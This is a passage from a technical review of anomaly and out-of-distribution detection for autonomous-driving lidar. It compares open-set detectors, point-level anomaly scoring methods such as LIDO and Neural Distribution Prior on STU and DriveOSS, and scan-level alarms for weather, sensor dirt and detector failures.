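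Several of these methods train on the kind of object they are supposed to discover. OSIS uses unlabelled street objects as unknowns, and Chakravarthy and colleagues use rare classes as examples of "other". A strict test would keep all unknowns out of training. Chakravarthy and colleagues reply that networks in earlier work generalised to new objects after training on varied outliers, and that their own "other" examples never overlap with the known classes.

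Their recall of 45.1% comes from a set-up in which poles, traffic signs, bicycles and motorcycles count as unknown, although they appear in training as "other". When the researchers made these classes known and kept only the rarest ones as "other", recall on the remaining unknowns fell to 26.8%. They conclude that a broader "other" class generalises better. But the two set-ups also test different unknowns, so recall may have fallen partly because familiar objects such as poles no longer counted as unknown. The lower figure is probably the better guide to recall on a new kind of object.

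The source of the examples also mattered when Choi and colleagues tested SECOND. Training on furniture evidently helps most with other furniture from the same sensor. For held-out indoor classes, such as sofas and bathtubs, pasted into KITTI scans, recall at an overlap of 0.25 rose by 42 points, from 25.3% to 67.0%. For five kinds of object pasted from nuScenes, it rose by between 6 and 21 points.

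Results on Rare4D are the best evidence that OSIS's ability to find unknown objects transfers. OSIS did not train on that dataset, and its recall there was only about five points lower than on TOR4D. However, the unlabelled points in its training data may have included some similar objects, and outside researchers can't check whether they did.

Training on unlabelled street scenes is reasonable, since any company with a fleet has plenty of them. But if the test contains the same kinds of object as those scenes, it is misleading to present the result as recall on new objects. To find out whether a system would detect a pallet it hasn't seen in training, a team should keep pallets and similar flat objects out of all its training data, including the unlabelled part, and then test the system on real pallets placed at several distances on a closed road.

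## Scoring individual lidar points

A pallet that the detector draws no box around may still return a few lidar points, which anomaly segmentation can catch. A network gives every point in the scan an anomaly score, and a program keeps the points above a threshold and groups neighbouring ones, usually with DBSCAN. The planner receives each group's position and extent as an obstacle of unknown kind, which is enough information to brake or steer around it.

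A system that scores individual points can back up a box detector. It ignores any group of points inside a box for a known object, and the remaining groups are things the detector missed. It would also ignore a stroller that the detector boxed as a bicycle, so the boxes still need their own scores.

### Thirty points among 100,000

Anomalous points are so rare that a method can have a high AUROC and still be nearly useless, because most of the points it flags are familiar. Suppose a scan has 100,000 points, and the only anomalous ones are 30 on a ladder. A method that flags all 30 and just 1% of the rest has an AUROC of at least 99%. But it also flags about 1,000 familiar points, so its precision is 30 out of 1,030, or 2.9%. To reach 50% precision while still flagging all 30, it could flag only 0.03% of the familiar points.

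The real proportions are similar. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) reports 87,499 anomalous points among the 193.9 million scored points in the STU validation set, or about 45 per scan of 99,000 points.

Grouping the points removes some of the errors. If the 1,000 false points are scattered, requiring a minimum group size removes most of them, but if they all lie on ten bushes, the planner receives ten false obstacles.

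### Why image methods transferred poorly

Nekrasov and colleagues adapted five methods from image research to Mask4Former-3D. This network predicts a set of masks and a class for each one. Each mask covers the points of one object or region. RbA, short for "rejected by all", gives a point a high score if no mask covers it. The void classifier has one extra class, trained on the leftover objects in SemanticKITTI. Monte Carlo dropout runs the last part of the network 50 times. The table gives Nekrasov and colleagues' results on the STU test set.

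| Method | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% unknown recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three networks | 86.74% | 58.05% | 5.17% |
| Void classifier | 85.99% | 78.60% | 3.92% |
| MaxLogit | 84.53% | 81.49% | 0.95% |
| RbA | 66.38% | 100% | 0.81% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 61.51% | 82.37% | 0.11% |

The networks often assign wrong labels with high confidence. An anomalous object usually stands in familiar surroundings, and the network gives it a familiar label. It tends to label large objects as pedestrians or vehicles, and in one scene it labelled a chair on the road "other-vehicle" with high certainty. MaxLogit can't flag such a point because the largest logit is high. MaxLogit does better than ensembles on image benchmarks but worse on STU. Nekrasov and colleagues attribute the ensemble's lower false-alarm rate to disagreement between its individually confident members.

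The anomalous objects in STU are also smaller than those in image tests. STU scores objects with as few as five points, and its share of anomalous points is about half the share of anomalous pixels in SegmentMeIfYouCan, a standard image benchmark that leaves out objects of fewer than 50 pixels.

Changing the network does not help. Mosco and colleagues tried the same methods on MinkowskiNet, a network that works on small 3D cells, and the ensemble's average precision on the validation set was only 2.72%. Nekrasov and colleagues got better results by changing the sensor. They ran image networks on the front camera's pictures and scored only the lidar points in its view. RbA had an average precision of 37.12% there, compared with 1.64% on the lidar data. The two figures cover different sets of points, but a gap this large suggests that colour and texture reveal many objects that a few dozen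 lidar points do not.

Adding the void classifier's extra class also lowered the network's panoptic quality on ordinary STU scenes, from 52.73 to 26.96 for known classes and from 80.99 to 23.88 for cars.

### LIDO: describing the known classes

LIDO, a network by Mosco and colleagues, is trained without real or artificial unknown objects. Training aims to group the features of known points so tightly that unknown points stand out. A MinkowskiNet backbone feeds two output layers, or heads.

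The semantic head classifies points. During each pass through the training data, the program computes a prototype for each class by averaging the feature vectors of its correctly classified points, giving more weight to those classified with higher confidence. In the next pass, the training loss pulls each point's feature vector towards the prototype of its class.

The contrastive head pulls the mean feature of each class towards that class's prototype and away from the others. A second loss penalises any known point whose squared feature length is below a cut-off r, which Mosco and colleagues set to 5. An unfamiliar object should then have a shorter feature vector than a known one.

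The final score is the average of two parts:

- the semantic part, (1 − highest cosine similarity to any prototype) × entropy, with the entropy scaled to lie between 0 and 1;
- the length part, max(0, 1 − ‖f‖²/r).

For example, a point with a highest similarity of 0.7, an entropy of 0.5 and a squared length of 2 has a semantic part of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and a length part of 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Its score is about 0.38, ignoring a step that rescales the semantic part.

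On the STU validation set, the semantic part alone had an average precision of 14.82% and the length part alone 16.67%. Together they reached 27.53%, so they evidently make different mistakes. The length part alone had a false-alarm rate of 100%. Its score is exactly zero for every vector longer than the cut-off, and if more than 5% of the anomalous points score zero, catching 95% of all anomalous points requires flagging every point in the scan. RbA's false-alarm rate of 100% is probably also due to many points being tied at the lowest score.

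On the test set, LIDO's average precision was 14.99%, almost three times that of the ensemble. Its AUROC was 93.67% and its false-alarm rate was 34.29%. LIDO processed each scan from the STU sensor in 90 milliseconds, less than the 100 milliseconds between scans. The ensemble took 2.6 seconds per scan when its three networks ran in turn.

Results on the scans with inserted objects are less consistent. Each cell shows average precision (%) on the single version, then the multi version.

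| Method | SemanticPOSS-OoD | SemanticKITTI-OoD | nuScenes-OoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIDO | 3.97 / 5.92 | 10.60 / 9.42 | 6.79 / 10.53 |
| MaxLogit, MinkowskiNet | 1.36 / 2.94 | 2.49 / 3.88 | 8.14 / 12.11 |
| Ensemble, MinkowskiNet | 2.54 / 4.87 | 4.78 / 6.21 | 8.26 / 11.30 |
| MaxLogit, Mask4Former-3D | 0.19 / 0.40 | 4.84 / 13.84 | 3.54 / 8.98 |
| Ensemble, Mask4Former-3D | 0.82 / 1.21 | 6.20 / 12.04 | 18.34 / 23.87 |

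On nuScenes, LIDO does worse than the largest logit of an ordinary network with the same backbone. It also lowers the mean overlap of the known classes from 72.7% to 60.6%, and that of bicycles from 40.2% to 5.1%. Mosco and colleagues attribute this to the sparse scans and the rarity of some classes. Bicycles make up about 0.01% of the points, too few for a reliable prototype. On the other datasets, the known classes lose between one and four percentage points.

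### From scaled cars to raised road

The other approach is to train on artificial unknowns. REAL used resized objects as unknowns and gave the network extra logits for them. LiON, by Xu and colleagues, let the network abstain from classifying a point, with a penalty learned for each point. Both methods predate STU and were tested on held-out classes in ordinary driving datasets.

*Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) presents a method that needs no object models. It makes artificial unknowns by raising points in the scan itself, a step called Point Raise, and trains the network to widen the energy gap between two sets of logits. The margin that Zhang and colleagues report implies an average precision of 10.68% for the method on the STU validation set.

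Much the same group then developed Neural Distribution Prior (NDP), which Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built on Mask4Former-3D. It raises points in a less uniform way, using Perlin noise. This is a smooth random pattern of hills and hollows that graphics programmers use for natural-looking textures. The procedure is:

1. The program picks a random road point and takes all points within a radius of 0.75 to 1.5 metres.
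2. It lays a Perlin pattern over this patch and reads off a value for each point.
3. It keeps the 30% of points with the highest values and rescales those values to run from 0 to 1.
4. It groups the kept points with DBSCAN and discards all but the largest group.
5. It raises each point in that group by 0.4 metres times its value and labels it as an unknown.

A point halfway up the scale rises by 0.2 metres. This produces an irregular hump of road that is different every time and resembles no particular object. Because there are so few artificial points, Li and colleagues gave each one 10,000 times the weight of a familiar point in training.

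### The score and its learned weight

The network outputs two logits for each of the K known classes, one for the class and one for a negative counterpart. Let P be the sum of exp(logit) over the known classes and N the same sum over the counterparts. The extended energy score is

S = w × log[(P + N)/P],

where w is a learned weight. Suppose there are three classes and w is 1. A clear piece of road with known logits (4, 0, 0) and counterparts (0, 0, 0) has P = 56.6 and N = 3, so S = 0.05. An odd point with known logits (1, 0, 0) and counterparts (3, 0, 0) has P = 4.7 and N = 22.1, so S = 1.74. Lowering all six logits by the same amount changes nothing, so weak activation alone does not make a point suspicious. With ordinary energy it does.

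The weight is meant to correct for class imbalance. Vegetation makes up more than a quarter of the points in SemanticKITTI, while pedestrians, bicycles and traffic signs often make up less than 1% each. A network trained on such data tends to favour the common classes, but a fixed formula scores an overconfident "road" prediction the same way as a low-confidence "bicycle" prediction.

To compute the weight, NDP turns the point's logits into a vector e of 16 numbers. It compares e with a learned table that has one row of 16 numbers per class, using attention, which mixes the rows in proportion to how well each matches. The mixture is a second vector, z. A linear layer turns e and z into a single number, and

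w = max(0, that number) + 1.

The weight is therefore never below 1. Since extended energy is never negative, the weight can raise a point's score but can't lower it. It raises the scores of points whose logit patterns were associated with artificial unknowns in training.

Points on the leftover objects in the training scans, such as bins, parking meters and lamps, get a soft label. If σ is the network's probability that such a point is unknown, the point's loss is max(0, 0.9 − σ). A point with σ = 0.6 adds 0.3 to the loss, and one with σ = 0.95 adds nothing, so this loss does not push σ above 0.9.

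The main loss, as printed, rewards high scores for familiar points and low scores for artificial unknowns. The rest of the paper requires the opposite, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the formula.

### Results and ablations

On the STU test set, NDP with extended energy had an average precision of 61.31%, about twelve times the ensemble's and four times LIDO's. Its AUROC was 99.26% and its false-alarm rate was 3.30%. The benchmark's organisers verified the score, and the test labels are hidden, so Li and colleagues can't have tuned the method on those labels directly. Average precision was lower with ordinary energy (53.75%) and with entropy (29.53%).

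The next table gives the ablations on the validation set.

| Version | False-alarm rate | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover objects as the only unknowns | 22.51% | 2.09% |
| Leftover objects and raised patches, both with hard labels | 8.28% | 11.03% |
| Without the learned weight | 3.02% | 58.69% |
| Raised patches only, no leftover objects | 1.92% | 67.10% |
| Full method | 1.43% | 74.24% |

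The raised patches matter most, since a network trained on them does far better than any earlier method in this comparison even without the learned weight. The learned weight adds about 16 points, and it also raises the average precision of a smaller MinkUNet backbone from 58.36% to 70.29%. With ordinary energy, a fixed correction based on how common each class is does much worse than no correction (23.87% against 56.88%).

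Setting the soft label's target to 1.0 instead of 0.9 still gave 73.06%, so its softness contributes little. Giving the leftover objects their own, gentler loss does seem to matter, since treating them exactly like the raised patches reduced average precision to 11.03%. These results don't include a spread over repeated runs. Changing the table's rows from 16 numbers to 8 or 32 lowered the score by about four points, so smaller differences between versions may mean little.

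Much of the remaining error comes from the hardest points. At the threshold that detects 95% of anomalous points in the validation set, NDP also flags 1.43% of familiar points. That gives about 1,400 false positives and 42 true positives per scan, a precision of 2.9%, as in the ladder example. NDP's high average precision comes from stricter thresholds, which miss more anomalous points.

Scores for whole objects are also lower. Li and colleagues grouped the flagged points with DBSCAN and counted an object as found if the group overlapped it by more than half. NDP found 25.58% of the test objects and MaxLogit found 26.14%, but the published recall and recognition scores imply about 1.5 false objects per correct one for NDP and nearly 90 for MaxLogit. Li and colleagues name imprecise boundaries as a limitation, so some missed objects may have been partly flagged, which could still be enough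 to make a vehicle brake.

Average panoptic quality on known classes hardly changed on ordinary STU scenes, falling from 52.73 to 52.37. But the road score fell from 71.46 to 40.37, while the terrain score rose from 30.79 to 65.09. The drop for road deserves attention because the training procedure deforms the road surface. It may be a quirk of the single sequence used for this check, though, because the road score on SemanticKITTI stayed at about 93.

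### Whether raised road suits STU in particular

The artificial unknowns, like most of STU's staged objects, are low and rise from the road. A network could do well by learning to flag any bump on a road surface, without learning to detect unfamiliar objects in general. Flagging bumps may be useful for a vehicle, but it would not help detect a load hanging from a truck or an animal on the roadside.

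The synthetic humps are a poor match for the shape of real objects. The program moves points straight up, so they no longer lie on the laser beams that measured them, and the road behind the hump stays visible instead of being hidden. At 20 metres from a 128-beam sensor mounted at 1.8 metres, successive rings of points on a flat road are about 1.4 metres apart. A patch there contains one to three short arcs, and raising part of them produces one or two raised lines. A real box 0.4 metres high would show about three rows of points, one above the other. NDP still finds armchairs, fallen branches and packages, so it must have learned something more general than the exact look of its training examples.

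The sensor doesn't explain NDP's lead over LIDO either. NDP trained partly on scans from STU's type of lidar, while LIDO trained only on SemanticKITTI. But when Zhang and colleagues adapted LIDO to STU's anomaly-free scans, its average precision on the validation set rose only from 27.54% to about 30%. The raised patches are a more likely cause, although raising points is evidently not enough by itself, since the method with Point Raise scored only 10.68%.

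SemanticKITTI is probably a weak check on NDP. Many of its leftover objects stand beside the road, but NDP's soft labels apply to this kind of object during training. Li and colleagues treated "other-object" and "other-structure" as unknown and reported an average precision of 70.12% for NDP, compared with 53.86% for MaxLogit, a result that probably reflects familiarity with bins and posts. The same table lists REAL at 20.08% and LiON at 44.68%, but those figures seem to come from a different test, since Xu and colleagues treated only "other-vehicle" as unknown.

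*Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds variety by combining the patches with boxes, ellipsoids, cylinders and random solids placed on the ground. For these solids, the program moves each point along its original laser beam to the nearer surface, which corrects the geometry and removes the road behind them.

Jiang and colleagues' network has a branch that tries to reconstruct each feature vector from six learned patterns of normal scenes. A large or unusual error suggests an anomaly. The branch uses a Mahalanobis distance to measure how unusual the error is, and it also draws on up to four earlier scans. It reached an average precision of 85.13% on the STU validation set, compared with 89.00% for a competing method, COVAL. They report the best result so far on that set from combining their branch with an ordinary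 segmentation branch. Scores have risen more than tenfold since the first baselines, but they come from 19 validation sequences of mostly staged road objects. The added solids also stand on the ground, so they still match STU.

DriveOSS would be a better test of NDP because it includes bad weather and objects on kerbs. Yan and colleagues did not include NDP in their comparison, so its performance outside STU's conditions is still unknown. Results would be more useful if they were reported separately for objects on the road and on the kerb, because a network that only detects bumps in the road should do much worse on objects on the kerb.

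### What happened to the other methods on DriveOSS

Yan and colleagues trained LIDO and three other segmentation networks on known classes only, then tested five untrained scores on each of the other three. The table shows results for LIDO and a selection of the rest. The last column is the outlier IoU, which is the number of correctly flagged points divided by the number of points that are flagged, anomalous or both. They set each flagging threshold to catch 95% of anomalous points in the validation scenes, then used the same threshold on the test scenes.

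| Method | Input | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Average precision | Outlier IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIDO | Lidar | 91.70% | 32.66% | 4.44% | 1.07% |
| P3Former, RbA | Lidar | 89.80% | 45.94% | 3.53% | 0.51% |
| LCPS, entropy | Lidar | 79.76% | 46.95% | 1.38% | 0.61% |
| LCPS, entropy | Lidar and camera | 78.67% | 54.44% | 1.59% | 0.57% |
| Mask4Former-3D, RbA | Lidar | 67.91% | 100% | 12.57% | 0.32% |
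| Mask4Former-3D, RbA | Lidar and camera | 45.43% | 100% | 5.79% | 0.21% |

LIDO has the best AUROC and false-alarm rate, but its outlier IoU of 1.07% means it flags about 92 points from known classes for every anomalous one. These flagged points also count as errors for their real classes, so LIDO's mean overlap on known classes falls from 40.99% to 22.98% once the threshold is applied. For traffic signs it drops from 70.31% to 0.16%, because LIDO flags nearly every sign as an obstacle.

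Mask4Former-3D with RbA has the best average precision and the worst possible false-alarm rate. It ranks some anomalous points near the top, which raises average precision, but ranks others at the very bottom, where no usable threshold catches them. A team could use it to catch a few objects with fairly few false alarms, but could not rely on it to catch most objects.

The methods rank very differently on DriveOSS than on STU. On the STU test set, LIDO's average precision was 14.99% and that of RbA on Mask4Former-3D was 0.81%. On DriveOSS they are 4.44% and 12.57%. DriveOSS validation scans have 86 anomalous points each on average, nearly twice as many as STU's. Yet LIDO's average precision on the validation sets falls from 27.53% on STU to 3.35% on DriveOSS, even though it had trained on data from the same model of lidar. The weather may be partly responsible, and so may the labelling rule,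 which counts even familiar bins near the road as anomalies.

No untrained score works well on every network. RbA has an AUROC of 89.80% on P3Former and 50.65% on the lidar version of LCPS. The maximum softmax probability, a sensible first choice for boxes, has an AUROC of 26.35% on P3Former, so that network usually assigns higher confidence to anomalous points than to familiar ones.

### Adding cameras

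Adding camera images gave no consistent gain on DriveOSS, although image networks had done well on STU's front camera. Adding a camera to LCPS raised the AUROC of MaxLogit from 46.06% to 74.57% but slightly lowered that of entropy and the softmax score. Adding one to Mask4Former-3D lowered both AUROC and average precision for all five scores. The camera improved that network's overlap on known classes by 13.46 points in ordinary scenes but reduced it by 2.65 points in the anomaly test scenes. Yan and colleagues conclude that features tuned for recognising known classes do not necessarily separate unknown objects from those classes.

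The test limited how much camera images could help, though, because both fusion networks received only the front image, while the scores cover points all around the vehicle.

Zhang and colleagues' network, ReinSeg, uses all eight of STU's cameras. It starts from the adapted version of LIDO and keeps it frozen. It divides the ground into cells 25 centimetres wide and summarises the eight images as 896 vectors. ReinSeg uses attention to find the image vectors that match each occupied cell, then uses the result to adjust the features of the lidar points in that cell. The adjustment can't exceed 10% of the length of a point's original feature vector, which limits how much a bad image can distort the score.

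ReinSeg raised average precision on the validation set to 35.67%. Camera images account for 5.65 points of this and improved results on 16 of the 19 sequences. The false-alarm rate was 10.61%, compared with 34.85% for the original LIDO, or about 10,000 false points per scan instead of 34,000. ReinSeg still did better than its lidar-only baseline when Zhang and colleagues removed, corrupted or misaligned the images. Its average precision is well below the 74.24% that NDP reaches without a camera, but ReinSeg trained without raised patches. Training a network with both images and raised patches would show whether images still help once the lidar branch has learned from artificial unknowns.

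## Flagging unusual whole scans

Rain, fog or mud on the sensor window can alter a whole scan, including the ordinary road and cars that box and point scores rate as familiar. A scan-level alarm gives the whole scan a single score, which can be used to judge whether the scan is unusual or whether the detector is making mistakes on it. The two often differ. For example, light rain may add stray points without hiding any cars, and a detector can miss a pedestrian in a scan that looks normal.

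### What weather, dirt and faults do to the points

Fog weakens a lidar pulse on the way out and again on the way back. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) simulates this by multiplying the intensity of a point at distance R by exp(−2αR), where α describes how thick the fog is. When α is 0.02 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 150 metres, a surface 20 metres away returns 45% of its clear-air intensity and one 80 metres away returns 4%. Droplets also reflect light, and if their echo is stronger than the surface's, the simulation replaces the real point with a false one in the fog. Tests in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) found a ring of false points around a lidar surrounded by fog, and fewer returns from the ground.

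The effect of rain depends partly on the laser. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) compares two lidars with different wavelengths in the same heavy rain. The 905-nanometre lidar recorded scattered false points from droplets and splashing wheels. The 1,550-nanometre lidar lost many points and much of its intensity. It also recorded dense clumps of false points nearby, which a detector could mistake for obstacles.

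The table lists the typical effects of each cause.

| Cause | False points | Lost points | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Ring close to the sensor | Distant surfaces, some ground | Falls with distance |
| Rain | Scattered droplets or nearby clumps | Distant surfaces | Lower |
| Snow | Flakes in the air | Surfaces behind the flakes | Lower |
| Road spray | Clouds behind vehicles | The vehicle ahead | Low in the cloud |
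| Wet road | None | Road surface | Lower on the road |
| Dirt on the window | Few | One sector, at every distance | Normal elsewhere |
| Failed laser | None | One beam, all the way round | Normal elsewhere |
| Electrical interference | Scattered over the whole view | Few | Often low |
| Shifted mount | None | None | Normal |

A shifted sensor mount is hard to notice because the scan looks normal. If the sensor turns sideways by one degree, a pedestrian 50 metres away appears 0.87 metres from her true position, but the number of points and their intensities stay the same. A program can detect a forward tilt by fitting a plane to the road, but detecting a sideways turn requires comparing the scan with a map, another sensor's data or the vehicle's own motion.

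Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, note that datasets of bad driving conditions mostly cover weather and contain few hardware or calibration faults. They released 27 routines that add lidar faults to recorded scans at four severity levels and label every affected scan. They show examples of the faults but do not test alarms on them.

### A threshold for a blocked sector

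A program can look for a blocked window by counting the returns in each direction, which takes little compute. In an example with invented counts, a 32-beam lidar fires each laser 1,024 times per turn, and the program divides the scan into 36 sectors of 10 degrees, so each sector gets about 910 pulses. Over 10,000 clear scans, the sector straight ahead averages only 640 returns because many upward beams hit nothing. Ten of those scans have fewer than 410 returns in that sector, so a threshold of 410 flags 0.1% of the clear scans.

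If mud covers half of a sector that normally produces about 640 returns, the count drops to about 320 and the low-count alarm goes off. If the mud covers only 30% of the sector, about 450 returns remain and the alarm does not go off. A clean sensor on a bare hilltop might record only 380 returns in that sector and cause a false alarm.

Counting only returns from beams that should hit the ground helps with both errors. With the sensor 1.8 metres above a flat road, a beam that points more than about 2 degrees downward reaches the road within 50 metres. If 20 of the 32 beams do so, they send about 570 pulses into the sector. Clear scans might average 545 returns from these pulses, with the alarm threshold set at 480. On a flat, bare hilltop these beams still hit the ground, so the count stays normal. The 30% patch of mud leaves about 380 returns, which now triggers the alarm.

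The drawback is that a wet road also reduces the number of returns. However, it should lower the counts in many neighbouring sectors, while a patch of mud lowers them in only a few. Using more sectors can also increase false alarms. With 36 thresholds that each flag 0.1% of clear scans, up to 3.6% of clear scans could trigger at least one.

Some lidars check their own windows. A fault table printed in *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) specifies a warning when dirt, frost or ice covers more than 30% of the window on three consecutive checks. The warning ends after five cycles without a fault. On a lidar with a full 360-degree view, a completely blocked 10-degree sector would be less than 3% of the window, so it would not trigger the warning. At 30 metres, that sector is 5.2 metres wide, enough to hide a car. No published experiment seems to have tested how reliably either kind of check catches a dirty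 window.

### Measuring how scattered the points are

Counts can't show whether the points that did return came from solid surfaces. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* proposes a score for this that needs no training:

1. The program arranges the points by direction, as in an image, and divides the image into cells.
2. In each cell it computes how similar the distances of neighbouring points are:

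   I = (N/W) × Σ w_ij (r_i − r̄)(r_j − r̄) / Σ (r_i − r̄)²

N is the number of points, r_i is the distance of point i, r̄ is the average distance, w_ij is the weight for points i and j, and W is the sum of the weights. A cell with only one point gets −1.
3. If the cell's average intensity is below the sensor's normal level, the program multiplies I by a factor that grows with the shortfall.
4. The program averages the results over all cells, and a low score means the scan is noisy.

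Four points evenly spaced in angle might have ranges of 10, 10, 20 and 20 metres at the edge of a car in front of a wall. If the weight for each pair of points is one divided by the square of the angle between them, Moran's I is 0.11. If the order is 10, 20, 10, 20, the variance is the same but I is −0.72.

The weights have to favour nearby points. The paper also suggests equal weights for all pairs, but the value of I would then be −1/(N − 1) whatever the distances were, because the deviations from the average always add up to zero. The intensity factor increases the magnitude of both negative and positive values, so a smooth, dim bank of fog could wrongly improve the score. In the heavy-rain recording at 1,550 nanometres, however, the factor made the rain easier to recognise.

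The test covered about 82,800 scans, one per second, from both lidars on trucks driving on public roads. Of the scans that scored below −0.4, about 16,000 contained visible noise and about 250 did not. These 250 false alarms came mainly from vehicles in the next lane, power lines and vegetation. If they were evenly spread, one would occur every five and a half minutes.

These numbers leave out the noisy scans that scored above −0.4, so they don't measure what share of noisy scans the method catches. The 16,000 flagged scans are 19% of the total, although rain and fog account for only 6.9% of the recorded hours. Dust and unidentified noise caused some of the other flags, but the paper does not explain the difference.

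The score partly reflects the severity of the weather. Scans in light rain or fog scored around −0.4, while those in heavy rain or dense fog often scored −1.0 or lower. Moving the threshold to −1.0 removed more than 99% of the false alarms but left only a little over 15% of the noisy scans flagged.

### Learning what clear scans look like

A one-class network learns a description of normal data and scores new data by their distance from it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues applied this idea to whole scans in *Lidar degradation quantification for autonomous driving in rain* (2021). They turned each scan into a 2D image of intensities and used Deep SAD, a method from *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019). Its network φ maps clear scans, the normal data here, close to a fixed centre c, and the score of a scan x is the squared distance ‖φ(x) − c‖². Deep SAD can also train on a few labelled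 anomalies, which it learns to map away from the centre.

According to the survey *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022), the rank correlation between this score and rain intensity reached 0.82 on simulated drives, so the score ordered scans well from light to heavy rain. The correlation does not show the false alarm rate at any particular threshold or whether a detector was failing. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* objects that a team would have to collect data and retrain such a network for each new lidar, or even for a new mounting position.

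An autoencoder trained only on normal scans should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, used one to decide when a robot in a tunnel should stop relying on lidar for its position. Their network rebuilds statistics of the scan instead of the points themselves:

1. For every scan, the program computes twelve numbers, including the number of returns, the density of points in occupied 3-metre cells, the median intensity, and the disagreement between the lidar's and the radar's position estimates.
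2. The network receives the numbers for 100 consecutive scans and tries to reproduce them.
3. The threshold is the 99th percentile of the error on clear training data.
4. The program averages the error over the latest 50 estimates and switches to radar if the average exceeds the threshold. It also switches if no new scan has arrived for 1.5 seconds.

The robot used lidar throughout both clear runs and switched to radar in both runs through dense smoke. This is a small test, and one of the clear runs followed the P-shaped route used for training. In one of the smoke runs, the lidar stopped delivering scans, which the timer can catch without any network. The alarm may also be slow. At five scans a second, 100 scans take 20 seconds, and the averaging covers another 10. Such a delay would be too long for a car driving into a fog bank, though a robot in a tunnel may be able to wait.

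A generative model of whole scans could in principle do the same job on the points themselves, by flagging any scan it rebuilds badly. *OmniLiDAR* (2026) presents a model that generates scans for eight combinations of weather, sensor and platform, but it is meant for making data, and no one seems to have published a test of such a model for flagging unusual lidar scans. A team would have to train the model on clear scans only, since one that had learned to generate fog might rebuild foggy scans well. Jiang and colleagues found that reconstruction errors of single points do not reliably distinguish anomalies from the normal variety of outdoor scenes. A whole-scan score built on the same errors could have that problem too.

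### Labelling the false points

Another option is to label each point as a real surface or as weather. The share of weather points can then serve as a score for the scan, and a program can delete those points before detection.

Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-based Detection of Adverse Weather Effects in LiDAR Data*, trained a network to give low energy to points on solid surfaces and high energy to points from rain, snow, fog or spray. Ordinary box detectors are not trained on their energy scores directly, but this network is. It labelled weather points more accurately than earlier methods and performed better in kinds of weather absent from its training data. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) adds labelled 256-beam lidar scans of artificial rain, recorded by day and by night.

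Simple filters work in some conditions. According to the survey *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), filters that delete isolated points fail when droplets form a dense curtain, because the points then have close neighbours. *Autoware in Construction* (2026) describes a dust filter that flags points with very low intensity. Each lidar needs its own threshold, since intensity ranges differ even between models from one manufacturer. The software keeps the flagged points until it has estimated the ground, because removing them earlier makes the estimate unstable.

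Labels on false points don't identify the points that rain has removed. *LiDAR Missing Measurement Detection for Autonomous Driving in Rain* (2023) proposes a two-stage network that scores each missing return by how likely rain is to have caused it. This should help distinguish a beam aimed at open sky from one that hit a car but never returned to the sensor.

These methods mainly aim to clean up or explain a scan. There is little evidence that the share of weather points is a good way to flag unusual scans, and a detector may work well after the program deletes those points.

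### Predicting the detector's misses

A monitor can skip the question of whether the scan is unusual and learn directly from the detector's past errors. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, built one for a frozen CenterPoint on nuScenes. They counted a scan as an error if the detector missed at least one labelled road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. A miss meant that no box of the right class lay within 3 metres of the object. The monitor works like this:

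1. It reads two early layers of the detector, which have 384 channels between them.
2. For each channel, it computes the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles over the whole map, which makes 1,920 numbers per scan.
3. A small network receives these numbers for the current scan and the three before it, which together span 1.5 seconds.
4. The network outputs the probability that the detector has missed something in the current scan.

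Yatbaz and colleagues trained the monitor on 560 scenes, tuned it on 140 and tested it on another 150. The detector missed something in 918 of the 6,019 test scans, or 15.25%. The monitor's AUROC was 70.4%. The next table shows what this means in practice, with the last column calculated from the published rates.

| Error scans caught | Other scans flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
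| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |

Random alarms would be correct 15% of the time, so the monitor adds little at its strictest setting. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using it only alongside other evidence.

The benefit of using several scans is uncertain. A version that used only the current scan had an AUROC of 68.6% and flagged 81.8% of the other scans when it detected 95% of the errors. But when the monitor also used a third layer, this false-alarm rate was no lower with four scans (82.7%) than with one (82.6%). The two-layer version was the best of seven combinations on the test scenes, so its lead may be partly due to chance.

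The monitor may also have learned to recognise busy streets, where a miss is more likely. If a detector missed 5% of objects at random, a scan with one object would contain a miss 5% of the time, and a scan with ten objects would contain at least one miss 40% of the time. The results for confidence fit this explanation. Flagging scans whose highest confidence score was low gave an AUROC of 43.6%, worse than chance, probably because scans with misses contain more objects and so tend to have a higher top score. Yatbaz and colleagues do not make the obvious check of comparing the monitor with a plain count of the detector's boxes.

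### Unusual scans and wrong detections

In the same study, Yatbaz and colleagues directly tested whether unusual scans are the ones with errors. They compared the feature vector of each test scan (3,200 numbers from three layers) with those of training scans that had no misses, and scored the scan by its average squared distance to the 50 nearest. This simple measure of unfamiliarity predicted misses only weakly, with an AUROC of 61.7%. Most of these scans were presumably ordinary, so the link could be stronger in fog or with a damaged sensor.

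Simulated weather provides examples of the opposite case, where the scan is clearly abnormal but detection barely suffers. The detector in *DepthFusion* (2025) lost less than 3 percentage points under the weather corruptions in nuScenes-C, an altered version of nuScenes. It uses cameras as well as lidar, so a lidar-only detector might lose more. An alarm that flagged all of these scans would correctly identify abnormal weather, but most of its flags would be false warnings of poor detection.

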